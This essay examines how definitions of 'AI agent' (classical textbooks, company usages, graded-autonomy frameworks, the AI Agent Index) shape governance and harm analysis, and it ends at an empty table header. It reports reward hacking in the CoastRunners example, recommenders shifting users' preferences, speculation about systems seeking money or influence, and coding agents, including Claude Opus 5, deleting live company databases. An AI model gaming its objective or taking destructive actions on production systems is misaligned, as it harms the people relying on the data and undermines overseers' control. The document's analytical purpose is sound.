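# Defining AI Agents for Governance and How the Definition Shapes the Analysis of Harm

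## What the term "AI agent" covers and what a governance definition has to do

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out several steps towards a goal. For example, a chatbot can tell someone how to return a pair of shoes, while an agent can try to make the return for them. Computer scientists, companies, lawyers and regulators agree on little beyond this rough meaning, and they apply the term to different sets of systems. When people write rules for agents or investigate an accident involving one, their idea of what an agent is influences which harms they look for and whom they hold responsible.

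Discussions of AI agent governance often refer to four parties. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts it into use under its own authority, as a shop does when it installs an agent on its website. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A third party is anyone the agent affects who did not build, deploy or instruct it.

### How a current agent works

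Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. On its own, such a model only produces text. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) stress that the same input can produce different outputs, because the system draws each word fragment at random from a predicted distribution. They also stress that the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, because its parameters stay fixed while people use it.

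A second program, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, connects that text to the world. It gives the model tools, such as an email search, a web browser or a command line. When the model's output names a tool in an agreed format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle is the execution loop. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it repeats until the model stops requesting tools and produces a message for the user (Bolin 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the whole system as a language model plus a harness.

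In May 2024, Google previewed an agent that would return a pair of shoes by finding the email receipt, filling out the return form and scheduling a pickup, according to *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024). In a loop of the kind Bolin describes, the task might run like this. The harness sends the model the customer's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns a call to the email tool, with the shop's name as the search term. The harness runs the search and adds the receipt to the text. On the next pass, the model takes the order number from the receipt and calls the browser to open the returns page, and on the pass after that it fills in the form. If the page rejects the form because the order contained two items, the harness adds the error message to the text too, so the model can correct the mistake on its next attempt.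 Once a pickup slot is booked, the model writes a short confirmation to the customer and the loop ends.

Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. The definition in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) centers on a language model determining the actions, their order and their number while the system is running. One therefore cannot judge a step apart from the steps before it. Sending a form to a shop is harmless in itself, but it can be harmful if the agent has just read the customer's whole inbox and copies part of it into the comments box.

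Memory also comes from the harness. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call, and a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When a Codex conversation passes a certain length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Some harnesses also store notes outside the model and feed them back in during later sessions. *Phronix* (2026) concludes that at any given step the agent can work only with what the harness gives the model. Once the history has been shortened, a warning that the customer typed early in a long task therefore has an effect only if the shorter version keeps it.

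Early agents of this type performed poorly. At a workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked one to reserve a specific book at a Washington library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Small error rates accumulate over many steps, so an agent with a 1% chance of failure at each of 50 independent steps completes its task only about 60% of the time. Agents have since become ordinary working tools. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

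### Thermostats, payroll programs and the textbook definitions

The word "agent" is much older than the technology. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of what became a standard AI textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because it has a temperature sensor and a switch, and Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig also apply the idea to a clock and to a calculator's square-root function. They say explicitly that they mean the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. A software designer can treat a clock as an agent if that helps, but a regulator needs a definition that does make that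 division.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Their own definition requires a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and it runs once and then stops. A spell checker that runs on command fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as a person types might qualify. Franklin and Graesser admit that a thermostat and a bacterium also qualify. They concede that the class is too large to be useful and suggest adding conditions, such as learning or mobility, to suit each purpose.

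They also separate two everyday senses of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another, the principal, with permission. They base their definition on the first, broader sense, but much of the later legal argument depends on the second, which is familiar from estate agents and lawyers.

In *Intelligent Agents* (1999), Wooldridge found a consensus that autonomy is central to agency, but still little agreement beyond that. He defined an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which was his first example, so he added a narrower category. An "intelligent" agent must also respond promptly to changes, take the initiative and interact with other agents, possibly including people.

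According to Gunsilius and colleagues, people now use "agent" more narrowly, largely for systems in which the model itself selects the actions and their order. Under this usage, a program that calls a language model five times in a sequence fixed by a programmer is a "workflow", although the classical definition covers it. The narrower usage excludes thermostats, but it also excludes a good deal of automated software that can do real damage.

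### What companies agree on, and what autonomy means

Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. Company definitions do differ. *Lost in Definition*, a January 2026 brief by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares them on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a large language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning or reasoning, collaboration with people or other systems, and perception of the environment. Autonomy is the only feature that all the companies require. They give the other six different emphasis or leave them out.

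Agreement on autonomy is also limited. IBM and Amazon's cloud business describe a spectrum from simple reactive agents that follow strict rules to agents that update their own behaviour. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but the consultancy McKinsey seems to include them, since it tells readers who have used a customer service chatbot that they have already met "a rudimentary version of AI agents". Under IBM's position, as CSIS reports it, something similar to a thermostat could count as an agent, but a fluent chatbot could not.

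CSIS warns that vendors can oversell basic automation by calling it an agent, or avoid scrutiny by calling a powerful tool-using system an assistant. A defence ministry that asks for "agentic capabilities" without defining the term could receive either. CSIS infers these risks from the loose vocabulary and does not document purchases that went wrong. To address these risks, it proposes classifying systems by their place in an organisation's decisions. Official texts offer little help so far. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act has no legal definition of "agent".

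Autonomy has at least two meanings. Russell and Norvig noted in 1995 that people had begun to use "autonomous" to mean something like "not under the immediate control of a human". They preferred a stronger sense, the extent to which a system's own experience determines its behaviour, and said a program that looks up every action in a table its designer filled in has no autonomy. A thermostat is in effect a two-row table, so it has no autonomy in the stronger sense, though it has plenty in the weaker one because it can run all winter without anyone adjusting it.

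For governance, the weaker sense of autonomy usually matters more, and it depends on settings as much as on the model. The Codex harness gives the model instructions about when to ask the user for permission to run a command. A user who switches from approving each command to allowing all commands automatically makes the agent more autonomous without changing its model or tools.

Agency is the property that makes something an agent. Authors disagree on whether it comes in degrees and whether a system can have it on its own, and some treat autonomy as one of its parts. Agency and autonomy are still worth distinguishing. For example, a coding agent that plans a forty-step repair but waits for a human to approve every step shows many of the usual signs of agency and very little autonomy.

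A system can qualify as an agent without being morally responsible for what it does. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as deserving praise or blame, which ordinarily presupposes that they understood what they were doing and had some control over it. The textbook definitions of an agent require neither, which is why even bacteria can qualify. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the technical definition does not require an agent to be a person in law, so the label does not confer legal standing either. Official documents tend to blur these distinctions. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that legal definitions attribute deliberation to what is really the prediction of text. An incident report stating that an agent "decided" to delete a customer's files describes what caused the deletion but does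 not settle who should answer for it.

### Three jobs for a governance definition

A definition used to make or apply rules has to establish which systems the rules cover, guide the search for harms, and identify who must act before harm occurs or answer for it afterwards. A definition can do one of these jobs well and another badly.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and explains why the wording matters. It distinguishes definitions used to build AI, to study its effects and to regulate it, and argues that no single definition need be best for every purpose. It notes that a statute's definitions determine what the law covers and how far an agency can enforce it. Courts in many countries also read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning. A judge who finds "agent" undefined in a statute may therefore think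 of someone who acts for a client, while the engineers who advised on the bill meant software that uses a set of tools in a loop.

The evidence that words steer attention is suggestive rather than conclusive. The review cites two studies. Murdick and others found that the definition of "AI research" affects which measures analysts use to compare countries, and hence which country appears to be ahead. Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical function, while policymakers favour comparisons with human performance, and suggested that this might lead policymakers to focus on future threats. Neither study shows that wording changed a law. But the findings make it plausible that an investigator who thinks of an agent as a model with tools will start with the tools' permissions, while one who thinks of it as somebody's representative will start by asking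 whose interests it served.

Deciding who must answer for an agent's actions is harder, because several parties contribute to what it does. In the shoe example, the developer trained the model, a deployer may have chosen the tools, and the customer gave the instruction. Toner and colleagues count the allocation of responsibility as one of the new difficulties that agents create. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her co-author Andrew Koh propose either tying every agent to a legally responsible human or giving the agent legal personhood and its own assets to pay court judgments. Hadfield and Koh add that the identity and registration systems for agents do not yet exist. A definition that mentions only software features does not identify the responsible parties, so the drafters have to name them elsewhere in the text.

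Most criticism of particular definitions concerns coverage. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems that lack the risk in question, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that have it. The first problem arose in New York City, whose council created a task force in 2017 on the city's use of "automated decision systems". A city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the task force spent most of its eighteen months on the question of what it was supposed to oversee.

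The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s erred the other way. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. The legal term was a stand-in for the danger but didn't cover all of it, a problem the Institute for Law & AI calls governance misspecification.

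Definitions of agents can easily be too broad or too narrow. Russell and Norvig's definition would bring every thermostat under the rules. A definition limited to systems that act without human approval would leave out an agent whose user clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without reading, even though the risk is nearly the same as with no approval at all.

Schuett (2021), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, proposes that lawmakers drop the general term and name the sources of risk directly, such as facial recognition or the ability to interact physically with the environment. For agents, that might mean a rule about unsupervised access to payment systems, whatever the vendor calls the product. This approach avoids many arguments over words, but it requires drafters to know in advance which features create the risk and to keep up as those features change. For example, American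 export controls of the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

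## Definitions by degree of agency

A researcher can ask how much agency each system has instead of deciding which systems are agents. The thermostat is then no longer a problem, because it ranks near the bottom. But the researcher still has to choose what to measure, and the main proposals use different measures, which draw attention to different harms.

### Four characteristics instead of a definition

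*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. It describes a system as having more agency the more it shows four characteristics, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without human intervention. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if it were designed to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far into the future.

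Their example is a literature review. Someone with a search engine has to type the queries, open the results, read the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the text. A more agentic system, given only the topic, searches, chooses what to read and compiles the document. WebGPT, an OpenAI language model with a web browser, could already do this to some extent. The user no longer has to say which papers matter, and may not be able to. The task is more underspecified because nobody dictates the method, the system acts more directly because nobody approves each step, and it plans more because what it reads next depends on what it has already found.

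Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to oppose the view that developers fully control what their software does. In machine learning, developers supply a goal and a learning method, and the system finds its own way to the goal. They distinguish behavior learned this way from bugs. A review tool that crashes has a bug, but one that ignores every paper in Portuguese because doing so raised its training score is doing what it learned in training.

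They insist that none of this moves moral responsibility from people to software, and compare the situation to negligent hiring, where an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes. They want investigators to examine economic incentives and company culture as well as the individual developer.

### From the characteristics to the harms

Long-term planning is most directly relevant to what Chan and colleagues call systemic and delayed harms, which spread through society and appear long after their cause. A recommender system built to get the next click gains little by changing what a user likes. One that learns by trial and error to keep people engaged for months can do better by shifting their preferences or beliefs towards whatever holds their attention. Chan and colleagues cite several studies that derive this incentive, and note that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed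 recommenders of this general type, but they concede that measuring the effect on real platforms remained an open problem. Another of their examples, a rent-setting algorithm that may have pushed up rents across the United States, illustrates how small decisions add up but is weak evidence that more agency makes such harms worse.

The loss of collective self-government follows mainly from underspecification and directness of impact. A system that needs fewer instructions and approvals is easier to put in charge of something, so organisations have a reason to hand over more. A society might do this openly, for instance by letting a system decide tax policy, or gradually, as separate groups each delegate a little and none sees enough risk to stop. Long-term planning adds to the difficulty, because citizens could examine a single decision and still not understand the plan it belongs to. Chan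 and colleagues draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that consent to political authority loses its moral force when people cannot know the reasons for its decisions.

Power may also become more concentrated. The authors borrow the term "coding elite" for the software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who control the algorithms behind much of modern life. They expect this group to gain power because large companies dominate the training of the biggest models, and because more agentic systems could take over work that algorithms could not previously do, such as running a business. Only the second reason depends on agency, since the cost of training would concentrate power even if the models only answered questions.

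Goal-directedness leads to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. In the video game CoastRunners, a program drove its boat off the course and kept circling, collecting points without finishing the race. Chan and colleagues place this under harms yet to be identified, because nobody can list in advance the shortcuts a system will find. They cite a finding that reward hacking can increase abruptly as models grow or train for longer, and they worry about the same behaviour in finance, health care or law. They also raise the more speculative possibility that money or influence would be useful to systems with quite different goals, an idea central to arguments about catastrophic risk.

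This account includes many people who never use the system among those harmed, such as tenants, voters and, above all, marginalised communities, which the authors say already suffer disproportionately from algorithmic failures. It treats companies and regulators, as well as developers, as accountable for the harm. It is less useful for analysing an ordinary accident. If an agent deletes one firm's files, the victims are that firm and its customers, and the harm is neither slow nor spread through society.

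### Four dimensions and their scores

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agency on four dimensions, autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. They derive these dimensions by comparing seven definitions from computer science, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's, but acknowledge that not every definition explicitly includes generality.

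Autonomy here means the capacity to act without external direction or control. The scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels of driving automation. At A.1, the system handles a single task and a person directly oversees the rest. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions, and at A.5, it does everything without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is contained, robustly aligned with human aims and very limited in what it can do.

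Goal complexity is based on the intuition that switching off a light is easier than setting a country's interest rate. A GC.1 system pursues one goal directly, a GC.3 system breaks a goal into subgoals, and a GC.5 system can also generate new goals without limit. One proposed proxy is the length of the plan a task requires, measured against how people would do it. Generality ranges from a single task, such as one game (G.1), through several different domains (G.3), to everything the human mind can do (G.5).

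Efficacy is the ability to affect an environment, and it combines two judgements. One concerns how much the agent can change: constrained impact is local and temporary, intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control. The other concerns the kind of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and often a reset button. In a mediated environment the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment it handles tangible objects without human help. The matrix combines the two:

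| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then score AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program), Waymo (a driverless car) and two language models. Newer models have long since replaced those two, but the scores still show how the method works.

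| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo scores as high on autonomy as Claude because it picks its own moves, though it can affect only a game. ChatGPT-3.5 can influence what people think and decide, but it relies on them to carry out actions. Tools raise Claude's efficacy, and a system's profile can change whenever a deployer adds memory, connects a new service or releases the product to millions of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing each deployment regularly.

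Each dimension calls for a different kind of oversight. Periodic review may be enough for an A.1 system, while an A.4 system may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy determines how much protection the surroundings need. A contained simulation needs basic controls, but a robot or a power-grid controller needs full safety measures and impact assessments. Goal complexity affects whether anyone can check the work. A reviewer can compare a document summary with one that a person wrote, but checking a long plan full of trade-offs may require help from other AI systems, or tools that expose the model's internal reasoning. Generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough. A narrow system seldom causes trouble outside its field, while a general one can carry risks from one sector to another and displace many kinds of work.

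### A factory robot and a live database

Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, since they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Under their own scheme, such robots should have "little agency" rather than none. A welding robot acts without human intervention, so its impact is direct, but programmers have specified its movements and it plans nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count autonomy as part of agency. On their scales, the same robot might score A.4 for autonomy, because it runs unattended under set conditions, and E.3 for efficacy, because it takes constrained action in a physical environment. That efficacy score would equal that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The robot might score GC.1 for goal complexity and G.1 for generality.

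The disagreement matters to anyone who works near the robot. The robot's intended outcome does not include a worker stepping within reach of its arm. An analyst who followed Chan and colleagues would have set the robot aside before thinking about that worker, whereas one who used the efficacy score would consider physical safety from the start. Chan and colleagues would probably reply that ordinary machine safety already covers robot arms and that their concern is software whose behaviour nobody specified. That division of labour is reasonable as long as analysts remember that low agency does not indicate how dangerous the robot is.

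The efficacy matrix has no suitable column for a coding agent that deletes a company's live customer database through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send commands to another. The environment is not simulated, because real customers depend on the data and there may be no reset. It is not mediated, because no human stands between the command and the deletion. It is not physical under the definition, because the agent handles no tangible object. If the deletion counts as intermediate impact, the score could be E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which column the analyst picks.

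*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports such a deletion, in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 destroying a live database that it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. The second case is particularly easy to misplace in the matrix, because an assessor who expected the agent to work in a test environment would have scored it under "simulated". The correct column depended on which database the agent could reach, and its permissions evidently included the live one.

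Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can affect the world more directly through API calls, yet they classify it as acting primarily in a mediated environment. This was defensible for a 2024 chat assistant, since most of its influence passed through the person reading its answers, but it is harder to defend for an agent that mostly issues commands.

Adding a fourth column to the matrix for live digital systems would be a fairly easy fix and would fit the paper's reasoning. The paper distinguishes environments by whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others. By all three criteria, a live database is much more like the physical world than like a simulation. The paper also calls the matrix a heuristic and suggests that speed, scale and reversibility might improve it. There is a good case for including speed, because a human supervisor has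 almost no chance to react in nine seconds.

The deletion is easy to place under Chan and colleagues' definition because its impact is completely direct. But directness does not measure the size of the impact. An agent that deletes a draft email without asking acts just as directly as one that deletes the customer database.

### Levels based on the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and measure it by what the user still has to do. To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, they ask the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, at each level to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

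At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks which literature to explore, and the user can comment or pause the agent but cannot take direct control. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs permission for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

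This scale differs from that of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose levels describe what a system can do independently. A highly capable agent that must ask before every action can rank low on Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency in their sense, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this distinction, giving autonomy and agency separate axes of five levels each. Agency there covers the tools a system can use and the data it can see, and a new tool counts only if it extends what the system can accomplish for the task at hand. Read strictly, that condition would exclude permission to delete the live database if the agent's task is to fix a login page, although such surplus permissions are a plausible source of accidents.

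Defining levels by the user's role focuses the analysis on interface design, on developers who decide when an agent asks the user, and on deployers who change the settings. Such levels are less useful for assessing harm to third parties. An agent that floods a shop's website with orders harms the shop even if the user approved each one. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a level 1 agent could take every instruction from a program that itself runs at level 5, with no human involved in either.

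Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government agency, non-profit or company, issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the issuer would test the agent privately. Giving the agent a new tool, such as one that can manipulate a database, could invalidate the certificate and require a renewal.

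One problem with the proposed test is that it partly measures competence. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the evaluator allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. The help it needed to succeed determines its level. An error-prone agent that its owner leaves running unsupervised would therefore fail the early rounds and get a low level or none, even though it is the kind of agent that deletes things by mistake. For a certificate, the evaluator would also have to record what the agent does when nobody answers its questions.

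### What the scores can support

All these levels are ordinal, so they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. A.4 is above A.3, but the step between them need not equal the step from A.1 to A.2. Adding scores therefore has no clear meaning. A regulator who added the four scores in each profile would get 14 for Waymo and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but comparing those totals assumes that one level of generality offsets one level of efficacy, even when the system drives a two-tonne car.

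Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add the four dimensions together, but their efficacy matrix does something very similar with its rows and columns. If the rows from constrained to comprehensive are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the columns from simulated to physical are numbered 0, 1 and 2, every score outside the observation row is the sum of its row and column numbers. A program with complete control of a video game therefore gets the same score, E.3, as a robot with limited control of a real machine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the relative weights may need adjusting for specific uses. In the observation row, an agent that only reads patients' files gets E.0, even though reading them may already violate the patients' privacy.

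Comparing systems on each dimension separately is safer than adding up their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, so on this framework it plausibly deserves at least as much scrutiny. Claude and Waymo also both match or exceed AlphaGo on every dimension. In the other three pairs, each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. Waymo, for instance, scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so whether a car or a general assistant needs stricter rules depends on which harms the regulator cares about.

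Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring causal impact by "empowerment", the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can pass on to its own later observations. This is the maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing actions, where A is the action, S′ is what the agent later observes, and I is the information that each gives about the other. The measure does not solve the problem, because it counts distinguishable outcomes and ignores how much they matter. An agent that can reliably choose among 1,024 desktop wallpapers has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can only keep or delete a hospital's records has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Only the environment columns are left to reflect how much the outcomes matter, and they have no category for live digital systems. The proposed cut-offs, 0.33 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, simply divide the range into thirds.

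Measures of performance have similar limits. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects tests for five dimensions of "agenticness": environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency across memory, context and intent). One test, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Nine best uses and one misuse give a score of 0.8, whether the misuse was a badly worded search or a command that destroyed a database. The index may still help a developer compare versions of a product, but it would be a poor basis for a safety rule.

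A regulator still has to set a cutoff. Chan and colleagues suggest a threshold of agency above which a system would not be allowed to operate in sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care or criminal justice. They do not say where the threshold would lie, and their four characteristics have no common unit for expressing it. Some scholars object more fundamentally that agency is not a quantity, a view that belongs with the definitions based on social relations.

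A line between levels 4 and 5 of the user-role scale would be clearer but easy to evade. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that fails unless its user clicks "approve" once. A safety framework might rate the second as safer, although in practice the two pose similar risks. Companies could comply with a rule against level 5 by adding an approval step that users click through without reading.

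An autonomy level is a better guide to danger when the systems it covers all do the same task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the user-role levels to sort companies' internally built agents by risk, cites the SAE levels for cars as proof that graded scales can anchor regulation. It traces the history of such scales to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. But a car has essentially one task, driving on roads, so a regulator can infer a good deal about the danger from its level. She can infer much less from an agent's level, because the same level could apply to an agent that reviews literature or one that runs a payments system. A separate five-level scale, used in an argument against building fully autonomous agents, is based on how much of a program's course the model controls and has the same limitation.

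*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more practical place to draw the line. It ranks systems by the rights they exercise without a human at the moment of action: access to data at every level, use of tools from level three, actions from level four and delegation to other agents from level five. A company would then choose the level for each class of task that balances expected harm against the cost of human review. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether an agent has permission to write to a live database than whether its goal complexity is 3 or 4. Scores can help identify systems that deserve a closer look, but a legal duty probably needs a concrete trigger, as Schuett's proposal implies.

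### How inclusion criteria shape the AI Agent Index

The choice of criteria also affects what researchers know about agents. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues to select systems for the first edition of the AI Agent Index, a public database of deployed systems. Because agency is a matter of degree, they needed a cutoff, and included only systems with meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o. The index contained 67 systems as of 31 December 2024.

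Of these systems, 50 specialised in software engineering or computer use, and the Index suggested that policy researchers should prioritise those areas. It also noted that many customer service systems did not meet its criteria. Because the count excludes these systems, the Index cannot show that coding agents matter more than customer service agents. The excluded systems may well matter more to consumers who deal with an airline's or a bank's automated assistant.

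The safety figures were low, though they are now mainly of historical interest. Thirteen of the 67 systems had a public safety policy, five had published results of internal safety evaluations, and six had external evaluations. The sample included 18 academic projects, which tend to publish their code but may not have a large company's safety department.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newest edition, replaced the earlier bar with four requirements that combine the work of Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Feng and colleagues. A system must meet all four. It must have at least intermediate autonomy. It must pursue complex goals, which in practice means that it can reliably make three or more tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to choose its tools and have write access to a computer. It must also handle vague instructions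 across a range of related tasks.

These cut-offs make the selection easier to repeat, but they also hide some judgement. Staufer and colleagues equate Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate autonomy with level 2 on the user-role scale, where agent and user share the work. The match is loose, because a system that does most tasks independently and asks for input on critical decisions seems to fit level 3, where the agent leads and consults the user, at least as well.

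Besides agency, the new edition requires a system to show public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub) or to come from a developer that either is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to certain industry or transparency initiatives. The system must also be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without engineering skills. From 95 candidates, the team kept 30 systems as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. The drop from 67 to 30 reflects stricter selection and is not evidence of how many agents exist. The first edition left out IBM's WatsonX for lack of agency, but the second includes a related product, watsonx Orchestrate.

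The user-role levels are informative largely because they vary within a single product. A regulator who assigned one level to the whole product would miss this variation. Ordinary chat in an assistant may run at level 1 while its research mode runs at levels 3 to 5. Browser agents mostly operate at levels 4 and 5, and with Perplexity's Comet a user can hardly intervene once a task has started. On business platforms, a company may build its agent step by step at level 1 or 2, then deploy it to respond to every incoming email at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but those triggered automatically by an event can run in the background without approval.

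Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 agents had no information on third-party testing. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI, which affects third parties most. Four agents that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents showed frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of those.

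These numbers describe disclosure, because the team read documents and did not test the agents. Safeguards may exist even where the team found no documents describing them, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 companies' entries. External testing appeared for six of 67 systems in the first edition and three of 30 in the second, or about a tenth each time, but these figures do not establish a trend because the second edition favours large companies with famous products. That focus makes the low level of disclosure more striking, though smaller developers may behave quite differently.

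The criteria also exclude agents that companies, including the leading AI laboratories, use only internally, and agents for a single profession such as law. The team kept Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code, but excluded narrower coding tools such as GitHub Copilot. Cursor, the tool in the nine-second deletion, is not among the 30 agents on the AI Agent Index home page either.

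## Definitions built on values, risks and benefits

Some researchers start from the interests at stake rather than from an agent's degree of autonomy. They list the benefits people hope to get from agents and the losses they fear, then ask how each changes as a system takes over more control. An autonomy score can rank two agents, but it doesn't measure harms such as losing a job or having a private message published.

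In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues (2025) base their definition on values, risks and benefits. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and publishes tools for building agents. They drew on earlier research about agents and on companies' marketing. In an appendix they quote about twenty descriptions, ranging from a 1994 computer science article to Salesforce's product pages and the summary that Google's Gemini model gave for the search "what is an AI agent". They warn that the selection is incomplete, so it cannot show how common any one usage is. Most of the descriptions imply only that a system can take at least one step without user input.

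The paper's own definition is stricter and covers "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A plan is context-specific if the system makes it for the situation at hand rather than following steps that a programmer fixed beforehand. An environment is non-deterministic if the same action can have different results, as on a booking website where another customer may take the last slot. An ordinary thermostat is not an agent under this definition because it makes no plans, although the paper does count "smart" thermostats, which learn a household's habits, as agents. All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, a write-up of a 2025 conversation, wrongly presents the definition as that of a fully autonomous agent, which is only the top level of the paper's scale.

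### Five levels of control

The paper's argument depends more on that scale than on the definition. A companion essay, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), sets out the scale with a line of code for each level ("llm" stands for large language model) and a note on who is in control.

| Level | What the model determines | Code pattern | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|---|
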